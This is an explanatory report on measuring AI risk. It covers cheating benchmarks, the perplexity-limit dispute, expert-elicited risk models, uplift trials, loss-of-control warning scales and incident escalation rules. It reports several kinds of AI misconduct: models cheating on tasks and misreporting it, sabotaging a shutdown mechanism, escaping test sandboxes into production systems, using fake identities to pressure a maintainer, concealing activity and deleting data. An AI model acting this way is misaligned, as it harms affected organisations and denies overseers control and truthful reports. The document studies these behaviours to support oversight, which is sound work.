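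A rate for one behaviour is easier to understand than an index, but it is still an average. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats 20% of the time in one and never in the others. The second problem would be much easier to fix. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

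Other testers get very different rates for what sounds like the same behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, behind four OpenAI models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported that its rate was 11% on CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in autumn 2026. That was the lowest rate of any model, and the next lowest was 39%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and may not include the same models, so neither figure is a general cheating rate for Opus 5.5.

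Even within one test, small differences between models may be due to chance. The AI Security Institute ran each of several models 475 times on cyber tasks and counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

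The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on a set of indicators, and an independent panel reviews the evidence.

Expert grades can cover things that no benchmark measures, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than today's. But they are harder to check than a count of cheating runs. A different panel might grade the same evidence differently, so a company's grade could change between editions just because the graders changed. The index is useful for questioning a company about its practices, but it doesn't measure how dangerous any particular model is.

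### When a benchmark stops measuring

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark measures a model precisely only when the model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. In item response theory, a test on which a model scores 95% gives about a fifth as much information about that model as a test on which it scores 50%. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so someone has to keep producing harder tests. The evaluator METR is finding this difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

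Saturation can make a risk index fall when it should rise. By late 2025, the best score on one of Concordia's cyberattack benchmarks was already 91.7. Suppose an index multiplies a model's capability score by 100 minus its safety score, then divides by 100. A model that scores 92 on capability and 80 on safety gets about 18. Its successor is vastly better at hacking, but its capability score can't go above 100. If its safety score improves to 90, the index falls to at most 10, a drop of almost half.

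**Gaming.** A developer can inflate a score by training a model on the test questions, and a model can inflate it by exploiting a loophole in the task. Some MMLU questions are faulty, so a score well above 93% is a rough sign that the model was trained on the test's answers. The US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to consider loopholes in their own tasks, as developers already do when they train models. Asking models whether they cheated doesn't work well. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, models' answers did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time (AISI). Someone has to read the transcripts and decide whether a cheating run counts as a success, a failure or neither. Counting it as a success would raise the capability score in a risk index even though the model was no better at the skill being tested.

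A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI suggests that what a model takes the test to be about may explain part of the gap.

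So evaluators can't correct for recognition by adding a few points of risk to every score. OpenAI also found that models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, which supports using such tests to rank models. The finding is much weaker evidence that a model with a 4% failure rate in a test will also fail 4% of the time in deployment. These are OpenAI's findings about its own models, so they may not hold for others.

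### The dispute over perplexity

Benchmarks can saturate, and models can recognize them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a measure that would avoid both problems. He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

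The calculation uses a model that has just finished *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text the model hasn't seen, testers take the probability it gave the correct token. The *loss* is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

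The text and the tokens have to match here too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which is comparable with OpenAI's figures only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and divides text into tokens in the same way. Otherwise, comparing losses per token can mislead. If one model's tokens average 4 bytes of text and its loss per token is 0.9, its loss is 0.32 bits per byte. A model with 5-byte tokens and a loss per token of 1.0 has a loss of only 0.29 bits per byte, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte for this reason.

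Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise solving problems and writing code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. These are the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*:

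| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is 12 points more capable. The index is Anthropic's own and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*. But a 22-point gap between two models with practically the same loss is too large to attribute to the choice of benchmarks. Mowshowitz makes a similar point from OpenAI's chart, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite almost three years of progress.

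Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. Under a limit they would want a worse score, unlike on a leaderboard, and they could adjust the training to make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)). A capability index is somewhat harder to game, since a developer that weakened its finished model would lose customers. But this deterrent doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, which are among those a limit most needs to cover.

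Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also cites automated misalignment scores that fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which would make a cap on pretraining look counterproductive. This evidence is the weakest part of the argument because it rests on four models and, as Kaplan concedes, growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison.

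Pachocki had already acknowledged much of this. Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses from the original post: losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to any task people care about, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The last weakness makes progress hard to measure. For example, reducing loss from 0.90 to 0.76 removes 47% of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but 23% if it is 0.3.

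Another objection is mathematical. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) proves that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. One reason is that it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model must choose between two tokens and always gives the correct one a probability of 51%. It is always right, with an average loss of 0.67. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten and 10% in the tenth. It gets the tenth case wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.24.

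The case against using loss alone is therefore very strong, but Pachocki did not propose that. Loss is still worth publishing, because a sudden drop within one company's models could reveal a change before any finished product does. Kaplan would track it alongside the capability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. If each of these measures had its own limit, nobody would have to decide how many points of monitoring evasion are worth one point of capability.

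## How do evaluation results become estimates of harm?

An index can rank AI models, but it doesn't estimate how many people they will injure or how much financial loss they will cause. Analysts turn test scores into such estimates by building a *risk model*, which divides a route to harm into parts, assigns a number to each and usually multiplies the numbers.

### Multiplying out a chain

Suppose criminal groups try to steal from companies, and each attempt must complete three steps to succeed. The probability for each step is the chance that the attackers complete it, given that they have completed the steps before it.

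| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success at step 1 | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success at step 2 | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Chance of success at step 3 | 40% | 44% | × 1.1 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | × 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $152 million | × 3.8 |

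*Uplift* is the increase due to AI, here a factor of 3.8. AI's help matters most on step 2. A safeguard that blocked only that help would halve the total damage, to $76 million.

When an estimate multiplies the success rates of each step in an attack, the estimated damage changes in proportion to each rate. Raising one step's rate from 1% to 2% doubles the damage, as does raising it from 40% to 80%. If attackers already succeed at a step 90% of the time, help with that step can add little, because even perfect help would multiply the total by only 1.11.

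The numbers in the "With AI" column depend on someone's judgment of how much a model that can solve certain test problems would help in a real attack. No benchmark provides these numbers.

### SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, ran what appears to be the first demonstration of how to make that judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybercrime group that attacks a large American company. The team estimated only one step of the attack, the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

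The evidence came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Cybersecurity experts looked at five puzzles, which had taken those teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of getting numbers from experts' judgement. The pilot used a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts had seven and a half minutes to study a puzzle and enter a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, because the organizers combine the final estimates mathematically. One expert's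 estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

The estimated chance rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that saturates Cybench. If nothing else in the chain changed, expected damage would grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

The researchers fitted a curve through the estimates to cover models that fall between two puzzles, using a Bayesian method that gives less weight to points on which the experts disagreed. The curve gives a probability for a model whose limit is a one-hour puzzle, although no expert considered such a puzzle. The researchers describe the curve as an illustration of the trend, and the data would not support a stronger claim. Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question.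 The five experts who gave figures for both the second and third puzzles averaged 36% and 35%, even though the third had taken the human team three times as long. One of the five considered the third puzzle more tedious than creative.

Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group thought that a model that could solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the help would be minimal, because puzzles are tidy and isolated while real operations are messy. More benchmark runs would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in real use.

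SaferAI's next study put the best Cybench score at 55% to 60% in late 2025, up from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so the pilot's range for a saturated benchmark probably applies now. No one knows whether criminals actually succeed that much more often.

### From one step to whole attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios of complete attacks, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the figures for a world without AI from case studies and security reports, mostly a few years old, and had an expert review each scenario.

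They then considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators of what AI could do. They wanted benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, that other researchers trusted, and that resembled real attacks, with fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Only Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws, were good enough. Several of the scenarios require the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark measures, so the researchers had to extrapolate from technical skill.

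Eliciting estimates from experts was the expensive part. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online introduction to the method. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, led the discussion between the two rounds of elicitation.

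For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the same kind of questions in the role of five different specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists four checks on this procedure, including whether the estimates shift sensibly when the attacker or the defender gets stronger. One check had a known answer, the time human teams had needed for the Cybench puzzles, but none compared the estimates with the results of real attacks.

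The researchers turned each expert's range into a probability distribution so that the total would reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. They then ran a simulation with repeated random draws, as Mengesha and colleagues did for harm rates, but took all the values in each draw from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves some of the links between the values. For example, someone who expects more attacks may also expect costlier ones. The simulation produces a distribution of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

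In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and AI that saturated both benchmarks raised it further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others it came mainly from a higher chance of success or more damage per successful attack.

The simulated experts are a weak basis for most of these results. In the one scenario that people also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so the human experts' estimates of the total increase were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense when that model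 could also solve all the easier ones.

In the remaining two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the drop comes from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the original data. Such ranges can understate rare, very large losses, which lowers the average. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1% chance of costing $100 million, the average cost is about $2 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare case halves the expected damage, even if they believe nothing has changed.

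Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most, are safer, but eight of the nine scenarios rely on estimates from one language model.

### Risks without a track record

Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of recorded cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which considers how to apply SaferAI's method to biology, notes that no comparable record of biological attacks exists, so experts must reason about events that have never happened. SaferAI is extending its models to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and is pursuing a more qualitative approach for loss of control.

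Harm from loss of control is harder to estimate because experts disagree about which routes to harm are worth modeling. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) asked participants to rank several scenarios by risk. Almost every scenario received every possible rank at least once, so an average of the rankings would not represent any participant's view.

Another approach starts from models' behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a loss-of-control score for each of 13 models predicts how often it fails in simulated scenarios, for instance by sabotaging a rival agent. Even a perfect prediction would only link one test to another. Estimating harm would still require a link between simulated failures and real damage.

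Test results are also hard to fit into the chain. Benchmarks usually report the share of runs that end in loss of control within a fixed number of steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains why that rate is not a probability per attempt. If 20% of runs end badly, the agent may have tried many times to get past a strong barrier, or only once to get past a weak one. A weaker barrier would make the first agent much more dangerous, while a stronger one would make the second much safer.

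Biological risk has a more complete model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It uses six factors: the number of people with various kinds of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack spreads, and the number of deaths if it does.

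Righetti supposes that a trial finds AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helps attackers plan. The share of graduates with this ability would rise from about 1% to 11%. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by an attack with such a virus would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

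Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's figures may have anchored theirs. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. The estimates from all three sources imply a five- to sevenfold increase in risk, but they are all judgements based on the same thin evidence. Most of the surveyed experts expected those capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

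### Measuring uplift directly

An uplift trial replaces one of these judgements with a measurement. Researchers give AI to some people and not others, then compare how well the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without some of their usual safeguards. Participants had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

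Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A gain of 7 points would double the success rate, and with it the expected harm in a risk model. A gain of 10 points or more, however, is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

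Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. AI probably gives a modest benefit of uncertain size, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

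The trial is also a rare check on expert elicitation. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the second figure was about five times too high. Righetti's model depends on similar judgements, which is a reason to trust its central estimates less. Jackson and colleagues recommend using trials to test individual parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole.

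A trial's results are only valid for the people and models in it, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that users with some university training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can better judge the answers. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Unlike a trial, SaferAI's method can at least be applied to models that don't exist yet.

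Developers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from a small trial than it can support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned laboratory work with either Beam, a new AI model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The report cites the small sample and a significant outlier in concluding that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But a small sample makes a trial less able to rule out uplift, and comparing two AI models can't show how much either adds to what people could do without AI.

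### Are such numbers false precision?

All these models are open to the objection that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks more reliable than the guesses themselves. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that more detail can create a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Nobody can check a model of catastrophes that have not happened against past events, as engineers can with flood models. SaferAI has not yet compared even its cyber models with real incidents.

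The formula can also be wrong. Suppose the number of attacks a year is equally likely to be 10 or 100, and the loss per attack is equally likely to be $1 million or $10 million. If the two are independent, the expected annual damage is about $300 million. If criminals attack more when each attack pays more, so that the 100 attacks always come with the $10 million losses, it is about $500 million. Most current risk models assume independence, partly because a model with ten factors would otherwise need estimates of 45 pairwise links. SaferAI's cyber models also leave out defenders' responses, which could lower the total.

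A commenter on SaferAI's introduction argued that it would be better to ask experts directly for the total annual damage, because they would take such reactions into account. The commenter added that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, the organizers' formula is just hiding the disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but conceded that this may not carry over to AI. SaferAI would like to compare the two methods on the same scenario but has lacked the time and money.

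The best argument for using numbers is that they expose assumptions that a verbal rating hides. OpenAI has defined one of its risk levels by whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Two reviewers can agree that a model falls short of that standard while one has in mind a 2% increase in successful attacks and the other a 50% increase. Once they have to write down a number for each step, they can see where they differ, as the two groups in SaferAI's pilot did.

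The precedent for SaferAI's approach is the first systematic estimate of the probability of nuclear reactor accidents, which American regulators published in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979. The estimate was contested, but it had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events. Risk from AI is harder to estimate, because reactors have fixed designs and engineers can specify most of the ways they fail.

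Exposing assumptions is a good reason to publish a model and its inputs, but publishing them doesn't make the total accurate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a series of increasingly detailed methods. The simplest names the worst case, and the most detailed produces a family of curves showing the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in that probability. Most AI estimates need something close to the most detailed method. The top of Righetti's range for annual deaths with AI is about 250 times the bottom, so quoting 14,000 alone would be false precision. Calling the risk "high" would also hide this uncertainty, and it would give readers nothing to check.

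## When should a signal trigger action?

Regulators and developers often have to act before anyone can reliably estimate the harm. A *warning level* summarizes the evidence so far as a single grade, and officials can agree in advance how to respond to each grade, as the United Kingdom does for terrorism.

### A warning scale for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale for the danger that people can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what an AI system does. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and borrowed the method from intelligence agencies. An *indicator* is a type of behaviour that would be worrying, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has happened. The scale has seven indicators:

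- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or the system's own operators.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs, including by leaving out key facts.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what is allowed.
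- **Goal misgeneralization:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in a new situation.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less aligned with what people want over repeated deployments.

Five warning levels sit above a baseline of 0:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
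| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in production (real use) |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale that corrective measures cannot stop |

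Evaluations mostly affect the lower levels. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. That result alone supports Level 1, and similar findings from other researchers would support Level 2. Incidents in real use are the main route to Level 3. Unlike an index, the scale involves no arithmetic, so nobody has to decide how many failed tests equal one incident.

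Some of the indicators, however, are too broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralization, reasoning that the model's goal is to complete the code rather than make it secure. They cite an analysis that found flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. If ordinary bugs count, that indicator will always be present. In February 2026 they declined to state a current level but wrote that the seven indicators had already appeared in production, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their own criteria.

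### Was the summer of 2026 really Level 2?

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent disclosures at Level 2:

| Tester | What the agents did | Indicators IST assigned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's production database | Unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization |
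| Anthropic | Gained access to three organizations' production systems, in 6 of 141,006 test runs | Unauthorized resource acquisition |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer | Unauthorized resource acquisition, deception, manipulation |

IST gave two reasons for Level 2: the behaviour had moved from test environments to production systems, and all three cases involved the same indicator.

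The scale's text could support a higher level. OpenAI's case has two indicators, which counts towards Level 3, and AISI's has three, which counts towards Level 4. The law firm Lowenstein notes that AISI's agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, which sounds like strategic concealment, another Level 4 criterion. But the Level 4 criteria appear in one list separated by semicolons. If an analyst reads the list as requiring all of them, AISI's case falls short because such incidents were not widespread.

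There is also a case for Level 1 because, as Lowenstein points out, none of the incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (Schneier 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), and AISI's technical report found no real-world harm (quoted in Willison 2026). The dispute is over whether "production" describes how people were using the agent or which systems it reached. IST chose the second meaning, which is reasonable because Hugging Face's database was real whatever the agent was doing there.

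Later evidence favours a higher level. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that on 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models, several during regular use. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The Loss of Control Observatory has also collected hundreds of cases posted by users. Taken together, these cases fit Level 3 better than the label "isolated" incidents.

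The three incidents rate much lower on a scale based on damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how severe and lasting the harm is. All three incidents would probably fall under the mildest, "deviation", which covers harm below the US government's threshold for a national-level event. IST's scale grades behaviour as well as damage, so both ratings can be right, but behaviour is more useful than damage for early warning.

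### Escalation rules for a single incident

A warning level describes the overall situation, but an official may need to know what to do about a single incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of questions that lead to one of three outcomes: escalate the incident to an international response, alert other countries, or discard it.

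In an invented incident, an AI agent at a Norwegian public health laboratory deletes twelve years of records on drug-resistant infections, along with the backups. Staff switch it off within an hour, and nobody is hurt. Doctors in nine other countries have relied on those records to choose treatments.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Yes, the logs show its commands |
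| Scope | Does the incident fall in an excluded field? | No, the rules exclude none |
| Immediate threat | Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have a dangerous model's weights leaked without confirmed containment? Has the developer lost the confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? | No |
| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with another recent incident? | None known, so officials assess it alone |
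| Severity | Is the harm at Level 4 or 5 on MIT's five-level scale? | No, Level 3 |
| Cross-border spread | Is there confirmed harm in two or more countries, or is harm still spreading across borders? | No |
| Irreversible harm | Is any of the harm permanent, with consequences abroad? | Yes: **escalate** |

If the laboratory had kept an offline copy, the harm would have been reversible, and officials would have moved on to a final question about near misses. They would have sent an alert if the averted harm would have reached Level 4 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise, they would have discarded the case.

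A "yes" to any part of the immediate-threat question escalates the case at once, even if nobody has been harmed. This is sensible because a developer can see that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

Whether an incident is part of a pattern is harder to judge. Incidents count as related if they share a technical cause and occur within about 30 days of each other, or if different models behave similarly within about 90 days. The Replit agent and a Google coding tool both destroyed users' data in July 2025, so those cases would form a pattern. The PocketOS deletion would not be part of it because it came nine months later.

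Gomez and colleagues tried the rules on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to discards. One discard concerned military targeting, which they treated as out of scope even though their rules exclude no field. They also give two accounts of why the mass production of sexualized deepfakes with Grok, xAI's chatbot, triggers escalation. In one, the images' combined severity triggers it. In the other, severity stays at Level 3 and only the cross-border question triggers it. Officials applying the rules under time pressure would probably disagree at least as often.

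The rules also suit sudden events better than continuous harm. Some chatbot users in many countries suffer psychological harm every week, so the answer to the cross-border question would always be the same and the case would stay escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal increases instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a safety institute monitors 200 risks, of which 4 are escalating. Its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

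| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Not escalating | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| Total | 13 | 187 | 200 |

The detector raises about 13 alarms, of which about 3.2 are real, so any one alarm has about a 25% chance of being real. Most alarms are false because stable risks outnumber escalating ones 49 to 1. Still, an alarm raises the chance that a risk is escalating from 2% to about 25%.

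Catching all four escalating risks would raise the share of real alarms only to 29%. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%, though a stricter detector will usually miss more. A second detector could also check each alarm. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, about 84% of the alarms that passed both would be real, but the two together would miss 1.4 of the 4 escalating risks instead of 0.8. However, two detectors that rely on the same news stories would make many of the same mistakes.

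Sidhu and colleagues warn that it may become harder to balance sensitivity against the work of checking alarms as AI systems and their monitoring grow. They also cite Yan and colleagues, who found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services. An institute that relied only on its detector would miss incidents like these.

### How likely must the harm be?

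A 25% chance may be enough for one response and far too little for another. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss that acting would avoid and *C* the cost of acting. Without action, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this standard cost-loss model to deciding when to send a case for review. *L* includes only the loss that the action would prevent, so if a recall would stop half the harm, *L* is half the harm.

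Suppose an alarm suggests that an AI product will cause $40 million in harm, and a $20 million recall would prevent all of it. The threshold for a recall is a 20 / 40, or 50%, chance that the alarm is real. At 25%, the expected loss is $10 million, so a recall would cost twice as much as it would save on average.

An inquiry can prevent harm only by showing whether a recall is needed. Suppose it costs $200,000 and reliably finds the answer. If the alarm is real, the recall that follows saves a net $20 million. The inquiry is therefore worth its cost when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds $200,000 / $20 million, or 1%. At 25%, its expected benefit is $5 million, 25 times its cost.

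For the same reason, a rough estimate of the probability is often good enough. Whether the true figure is 15% or 35%, the right decision here is to open an inquiry but not to recall the product yet. A better estimate matters only if it could move the probability across a threshold.

The summer of 2026 provides a real example of a cheap inquiry that paid off. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test logs and found three intrusions that the affected organizations had not noticed. Meta also found a previously unknown breach, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*

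An inquiry must also be quick. If half of the $40 million in harm happened during the inquiry, a recall would save only $20 million, the same as the recall's cost, and the inquiry would have been worthless. Inquiries also take investigators' time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models when an intelligence analyst should warn a superior, finds that if an alert has no downside, the analyst has an incentive to ignore the possibility of a false alarm and issue it immediately. Similarly, an institute that ignored the time inquiries take would soon have no investigators available for the alarms that mattered.

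### Rare catastrophes and costly overreactions

For catastrophes, the rule can justify action at very low probabilities. Suppose a danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real before the same detector flags it. The flag raises the chance to only about 0.16%, or 1 in 600. But if the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a $50 million precaution would prevent it, the threshold for acting is 0.05%, so the precaution is still worthwhile. Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluator METR, reasons similarly in arguing that AI's benefits don't justify even a 1% risk of a takeover (The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026)).

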